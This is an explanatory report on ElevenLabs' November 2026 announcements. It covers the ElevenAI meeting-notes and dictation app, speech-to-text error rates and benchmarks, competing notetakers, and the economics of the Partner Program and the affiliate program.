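# ElevenAI, the Partner Program and the Marketplace: ElevenLabs' New York announcements of November 2026

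## ElevenLabs and its New York announcements of November 2026

ElevenLabs is an artificial intelligence company best known for synthetic voices. Its software reads text aloud, transcribes speech and runs automated agents that talk with customers by telephone or on a website. On November 11, 2026, at its ElevenLabs Summit in New York, the company announced ElevenAI (an app for meeting notes and dictation), a Partner Program for firms that sell and build with its technology, and a Marketplace. The other four announcements concerned its existing models and agent platform. Most of the seven were previews or plans.

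### From film dubbing to voice agents

Piotr Dąbkowski, a former machine learning engineer at Google, and Mati Staniszewski, a former strategist at Palantir, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. According to ElevenLabs, they wanted better film dubbing, which led them to text to speech, the conversion of written text into spoken audio. Screen readers and satellite navigation had used text to speech for years, but the hard part was making it sound like a person. Staniszewski dates the company's first genuinely human-sounding model to early 2023, according to *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in Paris. The current generation, Eleven v4, came out in September 2026.

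The company has since built a range of products around that core. ElevenCreative is a set of tools for making media. According to the product page, ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative*, users can generate, edit and localize audio and video, so they can make a narration in one language and then produce it again in another. ElevenAgents is a platform for building and running voice and chat agents. Developers can also reach the models through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use another. A game developer, for example, can write code that sends a line of dialogue to ElevenLabs' servers and gets back a recording.

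A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can act during it. Suppose a shopper calls a store about a late parcel. A speech-to-text model transcribes what the caller says. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, uses the transcript and the store's instructions to write a reply, and can query the store's order system as it does so. A text-to-speech model then speaks the reply. A fourth model handles only the timing, estimating whether the caller has finished or just paused. ElevenLabs' documentation, *ElevenAgents*, describes this arrangement. The business that builds the agent picks the LLM from a list or brings its own. The business can also replace the chain with Eleven Realtime, a model that takes in speech and returns speech, or, if it already has a text chatbot, buy only the speech components and add them to the chatbot.

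### The turn to large customers

On September 2, 2026, the company announced that it had hired Ashley Kramer, who had led enterprise sales at OpenAI, as chief revenue officer. In the same notice, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that 55% of its revenue comes from enterprise customers. Six days later, when it appointed a chief financial officer from the payments company Adyen, ElevenLabs (2026) added that the share had been 40% a year earlier. The company does not say in either notice how large a customer has to be to count as an enterprise. Kramer's job includes the company's "partnership ecosystem", so her responsibilities include the Partner Program, which ElevenLabs announced ten weeks after her arrival.

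Smaller customers, including independent developers and creators, appear to have more than doubled their spending in the year to July 2026. The enterprise share seems to have reached 55% only because large customers' spending grew faster. Staniszewski told the Paris audience that annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts in force) took about 20 months to reach $100 million, another 10 to reach $200 million, and five more to reach $300 million at the end of 2025. His interviewer, the podcast host Jason Calacanis, put the rate in July 2026 at around $600 million, and Dina notes that Staniszewski did not dispute it. On that rough estimate, customers below enterprise size were paying about $120 million a year in the summer of 2025 (60% of $200 million) and about $270 million a year in the summer of 2026 (45% of $600 million).

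The company's own usage figures support the same conclusion as the revenue share, but they need more careful reading. At the end of September, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that its agents were handling more than 15 million conversations a week, three times the February level. Earlier that month, it had put the number of agents launched on the platform at 10 million. That averages about one and a half conversations per agent per week, far too few for a working call center. Presumably most of the 10 million are trials or dormant projects, and a much smaller number of busy deployments handles most of the conversations.

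Investors have backed this direction at rising valuations. The company raised its first round in 2022 at a valuation of $9 million. Its valuation was $6.6 billion by September 2025, according to Publishers Weekly, and $11 billion in February 2026, when it was raising $500 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital. Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) named conversational agents for enterprise customers among the intended uses of the money. The $22 billion valuation of September 2026 rests instead on a $300 million tender offer, in which employees sell shares they already hold to investors, so the money goes to staff and not to the company. This valuation is firmer evidence than a usage count because buyers paid it, but it reflects their expectations, since $22 billion is some 37 times the revenue rate that Calacanis estimated in July.

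Governments are also among the large customers. The company names Ukraine and Greece among those that have used ElevenAgents. Britain's position is more tentative. Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs lists five services on the UK government's GBP 14B cloud framework*, reported in September that public bodies could find five of the company's services on G-Cloud 15, a catalogue of approved suppliers. The £14 billion refers to the whole framework, and being listed does not guarantee any orders. An agreement the UK government signed with the company in June also included no commitment to buy.

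### What the company announced on November 11

The New York event followed others in San Francisco, London, Warsaw and Bengaluru. Enterprise agents had been the theme since the first Summit, in San Francisco in November 2025. In a release distributed by Business Wire, ElevenLabs announced improvements to its agent platform at that event, including easier connection to a client's internal systems. The New York announcements a year later were more numerous and extended beyond the platform. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026), published on the company's blog on the day of the event, lists them.

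| Announcement | What it is | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A service for adapting certain open-source language models, and ElevenLabs' voice models, to one company's own data | Planned |
| Interaction Engine | A system that manages the timing of a conversation and selects an LLM for each part of it | Preview |
| Memory | A record through which an ElevenAgents agent can use what a returning customer said before | Planned |
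| Routines | Automation in ElevenAgents for multi-step work before, during and after a conversation | Planned |
| ElevenAI | A team app for meeting notes, dictation and follow-up tasks | Preview |
| Partner Program | A program for firms that sell, build with or distribute ElevenLabs' technology | Available, by application |
| Marketplace | A new marketplace that ElevenLabs presents, with the Partner Program, as part of its enterprise ecosystem | Announced; opening unconfirmed |

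The Partner Program is the best established of the three. By November 22 ElevenLabs had a website for it where firms could apply, clients could search a directory of partners, and existing partners could log in to register deals. The company had earlier run a Commercial Partner Program for consultancies, system integrators (firms paid to fit software into a client's existing systems) and people who refer customers, so the November announcement widened an existing line of business.

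TecStudio's *ElevenLabs lança ElevenAI para notas de reunião e ditado em equipes* (2026), a Brazilian report from two days after the Summit, describes the ElevenAI release as an experimental preview. *Toplantı notları, sesli dikte ve yapay zeka ajanlarını bir araya getiren yeni* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Webrazzi, adds that the app combines meeting notes and dictation in more than 90 languages with AI agents.

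Murphy describes the additions to ElevenAgents in the future tense, writing that Memory "will let" an agent build up a record of a customer and that Routines "will allow" users to automate work around a call. On November 25, ElevenLabs' documentation listed neither among the capabilities in its overview of the platform. Staniszewski promised fine-tuning "in the coming months", and a speech model for financial services was still in development. By contrast, ElevenLabs had by mid-November published the model name developers needed to call Scribe v3, its newest speech-to-text model, along with its settings and error rates. A customer planning a project in late November could therefore build on Scribe v3, but a project that needed Memory or Routines would have depended on when ElevenLabs delivered them.

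The Interaction Engine falls somewhere between the two. ElevenAgents already has a model for turn-taking, and customers can already choose which LLM an agent uses. The company previewed a way to make that choice automatically and repeatedly within one conversation, using a cheap model for the routine parts and an expensive one for the hard parts. Its description included no figures for the savings.

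The Marketplace has the fewest confirmed details. The announcement lists it with the Partner Program under the heading "expanding the enterprise ecosystem", and it is unconfirmed whether anyone could buy or sell through it by the end of November. It is also easy to confuse with the marketplace ElevenLabs mentioned when it hired its finance chief in September, where creators earn money from their voices. That describes a voice marketplace, through which people license their voices for pay, and ElevenLabs had run such services well before the Summit.

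### The "interaction layer"

ElevenLabs calls all this the "interaction layer" for AI. In software, a layer is a set of components that sits between two others and lets them work together. This one sits between a person, who interrupts, changes the subject and expects an answer within a second or so, and an LLM connected to a company's records and systems. ElevenLabs wants to supply the transcription, the voice and the timing, plus the connections to telephone lines, websites and messaging apps. A customer might start a complaint on WhatsApp, continue it by phone and finish it by email, and should not have to explain it again each time. Memory and Routines would extend the layer to cover what happens between conversations.

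ElevenLabs has divided this work into research, product and deployment. Research produces the speech models, and product covers platforms such as ElevenAgents. Deployment adapts agents for each client, which ElevenLabs assigns to its own engineers and researchers because it argues that manners of conversation vary with language, industry and brand. This work is slow and skilled, and the company had about 800 employees in September 2026. A program that trains outside firms to do part of it is an obvious way to take on more clients than the staff could serve alone.

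ElevenLabs pays other companies, some of them rivals, for the language models that many of its agents run on. Its use of the word "layer" reflects a bet, explained in the notice of Kramer's appointment, that powerful models are now widely available and the ability to make them pleasant and trustworthy to deal with is scarce. If that holds, the owner of the layer can swap one LLM for another and keep the client. But LLM makers can build speech too, and OpenAI already sells its own voice interface. ElevenLabs has made its Realtime models compatible with OpenAI's development tools, partly to serve teams that want to switch from another voice API, but this compatibility makes it easier to switch in either direction.

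So far, there is little evidence that interaction matters as much as the company believes. ElevenLabs reports, from an analysis of its own customers, that voice agents resolve issues 31% faster on average than chat agents. But businesses do not assign issues to voice and chat at random, and people may well call about different issues than they type about. Callers also tend to stay on the line until the issue is resolved, while chat users may leave for ten minutes between messages. A fair comparison would cover the same kinds of issues in both channels and exclude the time chat users spend away.

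All of these figures concern conversations between a business and its customers. With ElevenAI, the company expands into the meetings and messages of a client's own staff, where people mostly talk to each other and the software must first transcribe what they say.

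## ElevenAI: meeting notes, dictation and follow-up tasks in one app

ElevenLabs released ElevenAI in November 2026 as an experimental preview, and people had to sign up for early access. The fullest press account is TechCrunch's of November 13, which Owen (2026) summarized two days later in *What ElevenLabs' ElevenAI app means for your meetings*, on the blog Pickuma. TechCrunch gave no price or general release date, and did not explain how ElevenLabs chooses among applicants or whether individuals can join without an employer. ElevenLabs does not appear to have settled any of this since, and it is also unconfirmed which computers and phones the app runs on. On November 25 the company's homepage, *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform*, still opened with ElevenCreative, ElevenAgents and the API, not ElevenAI.

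The name ElevenAI is easy to confuse with 11ai, a voice assistant that ElevenLabs released in 2025. ElevenLabs called 11ai a proof of concept in *Introducing 11ai* and offered it free to anyone who signed up. 11ai was for getting things done by talking to software, while ElevenAI mostly listens to conversations between people or transcribes dictation.

### From the meeting to the follow-up email

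Some notetakers send a bot into the call, where it appears as an extra participant, and others pick up the audio on the user's own computer. It is unconfirmed which method ElevenAI uses. An app on a laptop can also record in-person conversations, which a bot can't do because it needs a call to join. ElevenAI notifies the other participants that it is recording, which the law in some places requires.

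Next, a speech-to-text model transcribes the recording, and an LLM uses the transcript to write a summary, a list of decisions and a list of tasks. Suppose an architect called Priya tells a meeting that she will send the client fifteen revised drawings by Thursday. The LLM should find that sentence among several thousand words and list it as a task, with her name and the date. The LLM usually has only the transcript to work from, so if the speech-to-text model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the notes will very probably contain the same error.

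ElevenAI also keeps past meetings, which users can search or ask questions about. A colleague who joins the project in January could ask how many drawings Priya promised. Products of this kind generally search for passages that seem relevant and give them to an LLM, which writes the answer. A wrong answer can therefore come from a bad search as easily as from a bad transcript. ElevenAI can also use the archive during a meeting to bring up details from earlier ones. This requires live transcription, because the app has to identify the subject while people are still talking.

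According to Owen's summary, ElevenLabs is positioning ElevenAI as a team tool rather than a personal productivity tool, so colleagues will presumably share at least part of the archive. Where ElevenLabs stores the recordings is unconfirmed, as is who can see what. A manager who records a talk about one employee's pay, for example, would not want it to turn up when another employee searches for "salary". Owen advises people to involve their IT department before they record any work meeting with the app, which seems right because nobody has described how the preview handles data.

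Dictation uses the same speech-to-text technology for a single speaker. The user puts the cursor in an email, a document or a chat window and talks. The app transcribes the words, removes the "ums", fixes the punctuation and inserts the result at the cursor. This works in any application and in more than 90 languages. The editing can be wrong even when the transcription is accurate. For example, shortening "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" to "Wednesday" is usually what the speaker wants, but not when dictating a witness's exact words.

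The number of languages is weak evidence of how well the app handles each one. It also seems to come from the underlying model. A year earlier, Verma (2025), in *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime with lightning-fast multilingual live transcription*, gave the same figure for the company's live transcription model, including 11 Indian languages.

Most teams use words that a general speech model will not expect, such as product names, acronyms and clients' surnames. ElevenLabs says ElevenAI understands industry-specific terms in both meetings and dictation. How it does so is unconfirmed, but there are at least two established ways. A developer can train a separate model on the speech of one field. ElevenLabs did this with Scribe v3 Medical, which, as Murphy explains, can tell cycloserine, a treatment for tuberculosis, from cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. Alternatively,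 the user can give a general model a list of expected words or some background text along with the recording, a technique called context biasing. When a team takes on a new client, a list is much easier to update than a separately trained model. *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, the French AI company Mistral's account of its own speech models, reports results for context biasing.

Accounts conflict on whether companies can already fine-tune the model on their own recordings. TechCrunch reported, according to Owen, that the new Scribe v3 models let them do this. Staniszewski presented fine-tuning only as a plan, and referred to "voice models" without specifying whether these include speech to text. A team joining the preview may therefore not get a model fine-tuned to recognize its clients' names.

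The last step is to act on the notes. A company that connects ElevenAI to ElevenAgents can have an agent do follow-up work. TechCrunch's example is an agent that drafts an email from meeting notes. In Priya's case, it might take the task from the notes, write the client two sentences about the drawings and leave the draft for her to check. Anything more elaborate would probably depend on Routines, the planned automation feature. Murphy describes Routines that email a report, start a call or write to a CRM, a company's database of customer records. Priya's check is important because she will notice if a draft says "fifty drawings" instead of fifteen. If a Routine copies the wrong number straight into the customer's record, she may not find out until the client asks about the missing drawings.

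### Scribe and the counting of errors

All of this depends on the transcript, which ElevenAI presumably gets from ElevenLabs' Scribe models. The first, released in February 2025, transcribed 99 languages, timestamped each word and labeled speakers, according to ElevenLabs' announcement, *Meet Scribe*. The Decoder reported that it could distinguish up to 32 voices in one recording and cost $0.40 per hour of audio. Scribe v2 Realtime followed in November 2025 and transcribed speech live, with a delay that ElevenLabs put at under 150 milliseconds. Owen, following TechCrunch, lists live transcription as an addition in Scribe v3, but on this evidence v3 can only have improved it.

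A separate model, Cue, uses the recording and the finished text to work out when each character is spoken. In *How your transcript knows where each word is spoken*, Murphy (2026) reports that in ElevenLabs' own tests, Cue aligned an hour of audio in under a second and was more accurate in all 29 benchmark languages than every other aligner tested. In a notetaker, these timings could let a reader who doubts a line jump to that moment and listen, but it is unconfirmed whether ElevenAI offers this.

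The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word that nobody said. Suppose Priya says "Priya will send the client fifteen revised drawings by Thursday" and the software returns "Priya will send client fifteen revised drawing by this Thursday." It has substituted "drawing" for "drawings", deleted "the" and inserted "this". That makes three errors in ten words, a WER of 30%, though the transcript is still usable. If the software's only error is writing "fifty" for "fifteen", the WER is just 10%, but the transcript would mislead the client.

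The lowest word error rates are now below 2%. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measured 1.7% in September 2026 for a model from the Chinese startup StepFun, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). StepFun's previous model had scored 4.7%. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk contains 9,000 words, so a rate of 1.7% would still leave about 150 errors.

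That score is for finished recordings. Live transcription is harder because the model has to produce words before the rest of the sentence is available. Artificial Analysis gave Google's new Gemini 3.5 Transcribe 2.6% on recordings and its live version 4.0%, with the live text arriving 0.40 seconds after the speaker stopped, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER* (2026). This suggests that ElevenAI's help during a meeting will be less reliable than the notes it writes afterwards, if the app transcribes the recording again once the meeting is over.

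Scribe's own position is less clear. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reports in *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) that its model ranked first for accuracy among 32 live models on Artificial Analysis's list in September. Scribe v2 Realtime was among the models compared, so ElevenLabs was not in the lead at that point. Scribe v3 came out in November, after all of these measurements. ElevenLabs has published error rates for v3, but a developer chooses its own tests, and only a comparison on the same recordings would show whether v3 has caught up.

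These rates probably make the software look more accurate than it would be in a meeting. The app maker Inscribe tested five speech-to-text engines on 5,559 recorded utterances in *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026). The most accurate engine, Apple's, had a WER of 2.12% on clean recordings of people reading aloud and more than double that, 4.56%, on harder, noisier recordings of the same general kind. In a meeting, people also interrupt each other, sit at different distances from the microphone and rarely speak in sentences.

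### The errors that matter in a meeting

Figures, names and attributions matter most, because other people act on them. WER gives a figure or a name no more weight than "the", and it may not measure attribution at all. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test meant to fix part of this. The company Besimple collected 300 recordings of people saying workplace sentences in English and marked 1,482 values that have to be exactly right, such as phone numbers, dates and file paths. An LLM then judged whether a reader could recover each value from the transcript.

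Two widely used open models, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet, both had a WER near 10% on these recordings. Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and lost about 188, while Parakeet preserved 78.81% and lost about 314. Their similar WERs do not reflect this difference. A team choosing a notetaker would learn more from this kind of count than from the overall rate, although the recordings are short clips rather than meetings.

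Names are especially hard to transcribe because there are so many of them and the sound often does not determine the spelling. Writing "Freya" for "Priya" counts as only one error in WER, but it assigns the task to the wrong person or to nobody. If the address book contains a Freya, an agent that looks up the name might select her. A supplied list of colleagues and clients should help most with errors like these.

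Attributing each line to a speaker is called diarization. If the software gets every word right but swaps Priya and her client throughout, the ordinary WER is zero and the notes are worthless. Developers have often scored diarization by how much audio time the software assigns to the wrong person. A "yes" lasts perhaps a third of a second, so giving it to the wrong person hardly affects this score, even if that "yes" approved the budget. Mistral argues for transcript-based measures, which count misattributed words. Its argument holds even though it has an interest in the change, since it reports leading results for its own model on such measures.

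There is some evidence on whether better transcription leads to a better notetaker. Fyxer, whose assistant takes meeting notes, compared transcription providers and found that ElevenLabs' model had a 20% lower WER than its existing one. It then tried both on more than 6,000 organizations. According to a case study from ElevenLabs, 20.3% of the organizations with ElevenLabs' transcription went from a free trial to a paid subscription, compared with 17.6% of the others. If the two groups were of similar size, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

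But Fyxer's measures of note quality and engagement stayed flat during the test. They may have been too coarse to detect a few more correct names that customers did notice, or something else about the new transcripts, such as their speed, may explain the result. ElevenLabs also chose which customer's story to publish. The result supports the view that transcription affects sales, but it is weak evidence that a lower WER improves the notes themselves.

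### Rivals with the same two functions

The combination of notes and dictation, which Owen calls the new part of ElevenAI, is new only for ElevenLabs. Wispr Flow, a popular dictation app, added a notetaker on August 5, 2026. Android Authority's *The AI dictation app everyone is talking about just got a powerful new Notetaker* (2026) reports that it identifies speakers by name and searches across meetings. According to 9to5Mac, the notetaker was available for Mac at launch, and the company had claimed in March that its user base was growing by 40% a month. Wispr Flow says in its launch post that the tool works in Zoom, Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Slack without users having to invite a bot. It also prepares a briefing before each meeting and later links its answers to the moment in the conversation they came from.

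Fireflies began with meeting notes, and its homepage, Fireflies' *#1 AI Teammate for Meetings, Email, Chat & CRM*, now also advertises free, unlimited dictation wherever the user types. Speechify, best known for reading text aloud, has added a notetaker to its dictation under a single subscription, as 9to5Mac's *Speechify can now transcribe and summarize your meetings* reports. Laxis also sells both, and its product page, Laxis' *The AI Note Taker*, has the clearest prices. A free plan covers 300 minutes a month of meetings and dictation combined. For $15.99 a month, a customer gets 2,000 minutes and can ask questions across past meetings. For $29.99 a month, the minutes are unlimited and the app connects to two common customer databases.

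| App | Meeting notes | Dictation | Availability and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenAI | Yes, with search and live help | Yes, in more than 90 languages | Preview by sign-up; price unconfirmed |
| Wispr Flow | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, its original product | Notetaker released for Mac |
| Fireflies | Yes, its original product | Yes | Released; dictation free |
| Speechify | Yes | Yes | Released; one subscription for both |
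| Laxis | Yes, in more than 100 languages | Yes | Released; free plan, then $15.99 or $29.99 a month |

Granola is another direct competitor. It picks up the sound on the user's computer without sending a bot into the call, and combines the transcript with notes the user types. TechCrunch named Granola, Fireflies and Wispr Flow among the companies that had recently released competing features. IBTimes UK's *Top 5 AI Notetakers of 2026* (2026), published two weeks before the New York Summit, covers Granola, Fireflies, Laxis, Fathom and Otter, and there are at least five other AI notetakers on the market.

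The meeting platforms Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams also have their own notetakers, often included in a plan that the employer already pays for. Zoom also sells developers a transcription product called Scribe, which is unrelated to ElevenLabs' Scribe. Google can also build dictation into its own software. *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026) announced that Google's new model was behind dictation on Android and in the Gemini app for Mac. *Google says its latest Gemini transcription model can turn your ramblings into structured text* (Holt, 2026) reported that the model would soon work in any text field in the Chrome browser. Google and Fireflies offer dictation for free, so ElevenLabs will find it hard to charge for dictation in ElevenAI.

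### One app, late to a crowded market

The case for a combined app is mostly administrative. A company would need one contract, one security review and one place to correct the spelling of a client's name. The last benefit requires ElevenAI to share its vocabulary between meetings and dictation, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Fireflies and Wispr Flow can offer the same convenience and are already on sale, so these benefits don't favor ElevenAI over them.

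ElevenLabs has its own speech-to-text model, Scribe, while many makers of notetakers have none. At Scribe's original price of $0.40 an hour, the 2,000 minutes in Laxis's middle plan would cost about $13 to transcribe, out of a subscription of $15.99. A company that had to buy transcription at that rate would have almost nothing left for heavy users, whereas ElevenLabs pays only the cost of running the model. But $0.40 is a list price from early 2025, and large buyers rarely pay the list price. Competition is also eroding the advantage. 24/7 Wall St. remarks of StepFun's result that American companies are finding it harder to defend their transcription prices. Owning the model also puts ElevenLabs in an awkward position, because it is now preparing to compete with customers such as Fyxer, which uses it as its only transcription provider.

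The connection to ElevenAgents is a better reason to choose ElevenAI, at least for companies that already use the platform. Their agents may already have access to the customer database and permission to send email, so a promise made in a meeting could become a task without much new work. According to Owen's summary, TechCrunch suggested that ElevenLabs may want to give its enterprise clients an alternative to licensing a separate notetaker, rather than compete for the whole productivity market. ElevenLabs has not confirmed this, but it would fit the company's shift toward large customers. It would also make the late arrival matter much less, because a client that gets ElevenAI as part of a larger contract doesn't have to consider it the best notetaker available.

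For everyone else the connection is less useful, because rivals also let other companies' agents use their notes. Wispr Flow users can pull transcripts into Claude, ChatGPT or their team's own agents through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. So a team can keep the notetaker it likes and still have an agent write the email.

ElevenLabs' late entry will matter less if customers can switch apps easily. An archive of two years' meetings is a strong reason to stay with one app, but Wispr Flow already offers to import notes from Granola with one click. If such imports become normal, ElevenLabs could attract teams that started elsewhere and lose them just as quickly. Accuracy on a team's own meetings would then matter more. A team admitted to the preview can measure that without waiting for a benchmark by running ElevenAI alongside its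 current notetaker for a week, with everyone's agreement, and counting the wrong names, wrong figures and misattributed promises in each.

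## The Partner Program: who can join, what partners do and how they earn

Firms in the Partner Program bring ElevenLabs' voice agents and audio tools to other companies. Some recommend the technology, some integrate it into a client's systems, and some build it into their own products. ElevenLabs aims the program at firms that serve enterprises. A partner that does technical work will probably earn more from its enterprise clients than from ElevenLabs.

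### Four kinds of partner

Consultancies and system integrators have the broadest job. They help a client decide which calls an agent should take, connect the agent to the client's records and phone lines, and then keep it running, which the trade calls managed services. TELUS Digital, part of a Canadian telecoms group, is typical. According to Pipeline, it leads the implementation for clients that adopt ElevenAgents, connects the platform to software such as Salesforce and Zendesk, and runs it after launch. TELUS Digital and most of the other firms described here made separate agreements with ElevenLabs, several of them months before the program existed. It is unconfirmed which of them ElevenLabs has since enrolled.

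Technology companies build ElevenLabs' technology into products they already sell. IBM's *Enterprise AI Finds its Voice* (2026) announced in March that ElevenLabs' text to speech and speech to text were coming to watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for coordinating AI agents. IBM clients can then give their agents a voice without finding a separate supplier. Telecompaper's *NTT Docomo Business X and ElevenLabs link voice AI to enterprise telephony* reports that a telecoms company in Japan is connecting ElevenAgents to businesses' existing phone systems, including the private exchanges that route calls inside an office. An ElevenLabs job advertisement on Jobverse lists the company's goals for such partnerships: sales that partners bring in, joint sales, and growth in usage.

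Cloud providers contribute their cloud marketplaces, where a company can, for example, buy ElevenLabs' services and pay for them on its AWS invoice.

Investment firms introduce ElevenLabs to the companies they own, but do not build or sell the technology themselves. A private equity firm may own thirty companies, several of them with call centers, and ElevenLabs can meet all of them through that one firm. The investor gains if its companies cut their costs and it can later sell them for more. It is unconfirmed whether ElevenLabs also pays investors for the introductions. ElevenLabs links the other three kinds of partner to its public directory but not the investors, presumably because clients use the directory to find someone to build an agent.

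Some firms fit more than one description. BCG advises clients on conversational agents, and in February it announced that it would also embed ElevenLabs' technology in a customer engagement product from BCG X, its technology division (BCG, 2026). DXC Technology, a large American IT services firm, plans to use the voice technology internally first, as "customer zero", and then include it in what it builds for clients, according to *DXC's LabX Ups The Volume On AI With ElevenLabs Voice Agent Partnership* (Kovar, 2026). It also invested in ElevenLabs' $500 million funding round, as *DXC and ElevenLabs Announce Strategic Partnership to Scale Enterprise AI* (DXC Technology, 2026) disclosed on the same day.

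A client that asks DXC which voice agent to buy should therefore know that DXC owns part of one supplier. DXC has presumably studied the supplier it invested in, so its advice may still be good, but the client would be wise to ask someone else as well.

### From application to registered deal

Firms apply through the program's website. The entry requirements and referral fee rates are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether ElevenLabs charges partners to join or ranks them in levels, as many software companies do. ElevenLabs directs applicants to a page on how partners earn, get certified and apply, so some of the answers may be there.

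Partners train and get certified in Partner Academy, which is probably very new. By April 2026 ElevenLabs was advertising for its first Partner Enablement Manager, who would build the training for resellers, integrators and technology partners more or less from nothing, according to a copy of the notice on Jobverse. Candidates needed experience with certification programs and the ability to read API documentation and lead a technical workshop, so the company evidently wanted more than a course for salespeople. Its stated aim was for partners to sell and deliver the technology as effectively as its own teams.

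That is a high standard, because ElevenLabs' own engineers can ask the people who built the models. A certificate shows that someone has studied the platform, but it is much weaker evidence that they can keep an agent working in a busy call center, so a client should still ask to hear an agent the firm has already launched.

Deal registration settles who gets credit for a sale. Suppose a consultancy spends two months persuading a hotel group to try a voice agent for bookings, and the hotel group then signs a contract directly with ElevenLabs. The contract doesn't show the consultancy's part in the sale. If the consultancy has registered the hotel group as a prospective customer, it has a dated record of its claim.

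The record matters more at ElevenLabs than at a company that sells only through partners, because ElevenLabs has its own enterprise sales team. TELUS Digital's clients, for example, can contract with ElevenLabs directly. Software suppliers usually check whether anyone else is already pursuing the customer, then protect the registration for a fixed period. ElevenLabs' rules on this are unconfirmed, so a firm would do well to ask before joining how long a registration lasts and whether it protects the firm against ElevenLabs' own salespeople.

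Partners can also log in to get sales material. The public directory may be worth more to a little-known firm, because a client who searches it is presumably already interested in ElevenLabs and only needs someone to do the work. The benefit depends on how many firms the directory lists and which ones appear first, since a small studio far down a long list will not get many calls.

### Who pays whom

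ElevenLabs tells partners they can earn "referral fees and recurring revenue from consulting, implementation and managed services". For a referral, the customer pays ElevenLabs, which pays the partner a fee for bringing the customer in. For the other work, the client pays the partner for its time and expertise, and normally pays ElevenLabs separately for the technology. LiveUCX, an integrator, sells a voice agent for Amazon's call center software on these terms. In its AWS Marketplace listing, *ElevenLabs Voice Agent for Amazon Connect*, LiveUCX tells clients to pay ElevenLabs directly and promises "no markup".

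Some invented prices show how the two kinds of income compare. Say the hotel group pays the consultancy $60,000 to build the agent and $3,000 a month to run it, and pays ElevenLabs $5,000 a month for usage. In the first year, the consultancy earns $96,000 from the hotel group:

$60,000 + (12 × $3,000) = $96,000

ElevenLabs receives $60,000 over the same period. If it paid the consultancy a referral fee of 22%, the top rate in its separate program for individual affiliates, the fee would be $13,200. The consultancy would welcome the extra income but probably wouldn't choose its clients for it. A firm that only makes introductions would earn only the $13,200, so the unconfirmed fee rate matters far more to such a firm.

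In the second year the building work is finished, and only the $3,000 a month continues. "Recurring revenue" therefore mostly means managed services. Consulting and implementation bring in repeat income only if the client keeps commissioning new agents or changes to the existing one.

A technology company, by contrast, charges its customers for a product that includes ElevenLabs' voices. It may in turn pay ElevenLabs for the speech those customers generate and keep the difference. The terms of IBM's arrangement are unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether an integrator can buy usage from ElevenLabs at a discount and resell it. The job advertisement for the training manager mentions resellers, but ElevenLabs does not list a resale margin among the ways partners earn.

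### What was new in 2026

ElevenLabs was running an earlier Commercial Partner Program by September 2025. Firms applied through a form, and ElevenLabs sent terms only to those it considered a good fit. It did not recognize referrals until both sides had signed an agreement. Any fees depended on that agreement, so partners could have had different rates. In October 2025, the software firm Impressit announced that it was an "early ElevenLabs partner" and described its plans for mid-sized and large clients, but it did not give the terms of its partnership (Impressit, 2025).

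For consultancies and integrators, the 2026 program is largely the old one under a new name. It still pays referral fees, but people who only make referrals no longer have their own category. ElevenLabs had already begun to widen its range of partners before November. It put its products on Google's cloud marketplace in 2025, was working with IBM by March 2026, and had also signed up BCG and DXC.

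The 2026 program adds a category for investment firms and, more importantly, shared support for partners. ElevenLabs mentioned no academy, directory or deal registration when it described the 2025 program. It may have trained or listed some partners informally before then, but a firm joining in November 2026 could see in advance what kind of support it would get. This is useful for firms that ElevenLabs would not have approached itself, whereas Deloitte can negotiate its own arrangement.

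| | Commercial Partner Program (2025) | Partner Program (November 2026) | Creator Affiliate Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Consultancies, system integrators, referrers | Consultancies, system integrators, technology companies, cloud providers, investment firms | Individual adults |
| How to join | Form, then a signed agreement | Application | Online sign-up |
| What ElevenLabs pays | Fees set in each agreement | Referral fees; rates unconfirmed | 22% or 11% of a customer's payments for 12 months |
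| Pays on enterprise sales | Depends on the agreement | Rates and conditions unconfirmed | No |

### The affiliate program for individuals

The Creator Affiliate Program is separate, and its rates are public. Affiliates post a personal link, for example under a video or in a newsletter. If someone follows the link and buys a subscription, the affiliate earns a share of the payments for the first 12 months. Under ElevenLabs' terms of June 10, 2026, the share is 22% for the Starter, Creator, Pro and Scale plans and 11% for the Business plan. Affiliates earn nothing on Enterprise purchases.

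A customer who pays $100 a month on one of the 22% plans and stays all year is therefore worth $264 to the affiliate:

$100 × 12 × 0.22 = $264

At the Business rate, the same spending would yield $132. If the customer on the 22% plan cancels after four monthly payments, the affiliate gets $88. The affiliate gets nothing after the first year, even if the customer stays, so maintaining a steady income requires continually bringing in new subscribers. *Affiliates program*, an older ElevenLabs guide, gives more optimistic examples. In one, twenty people take the Pro plan at $99 a month, all of them stay for the full year, and the affiliate makes $5,227.20.

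The same guide allows 90 days between the click and the purchase and sets a minimum payout of $5. Under the June terms, a commission from January would arrive at the end of April through PartnerStack, a company that manages such programs. ElevenLabs tells new affiliates that the delay covers the period in which customers can dispute a credit card charge.

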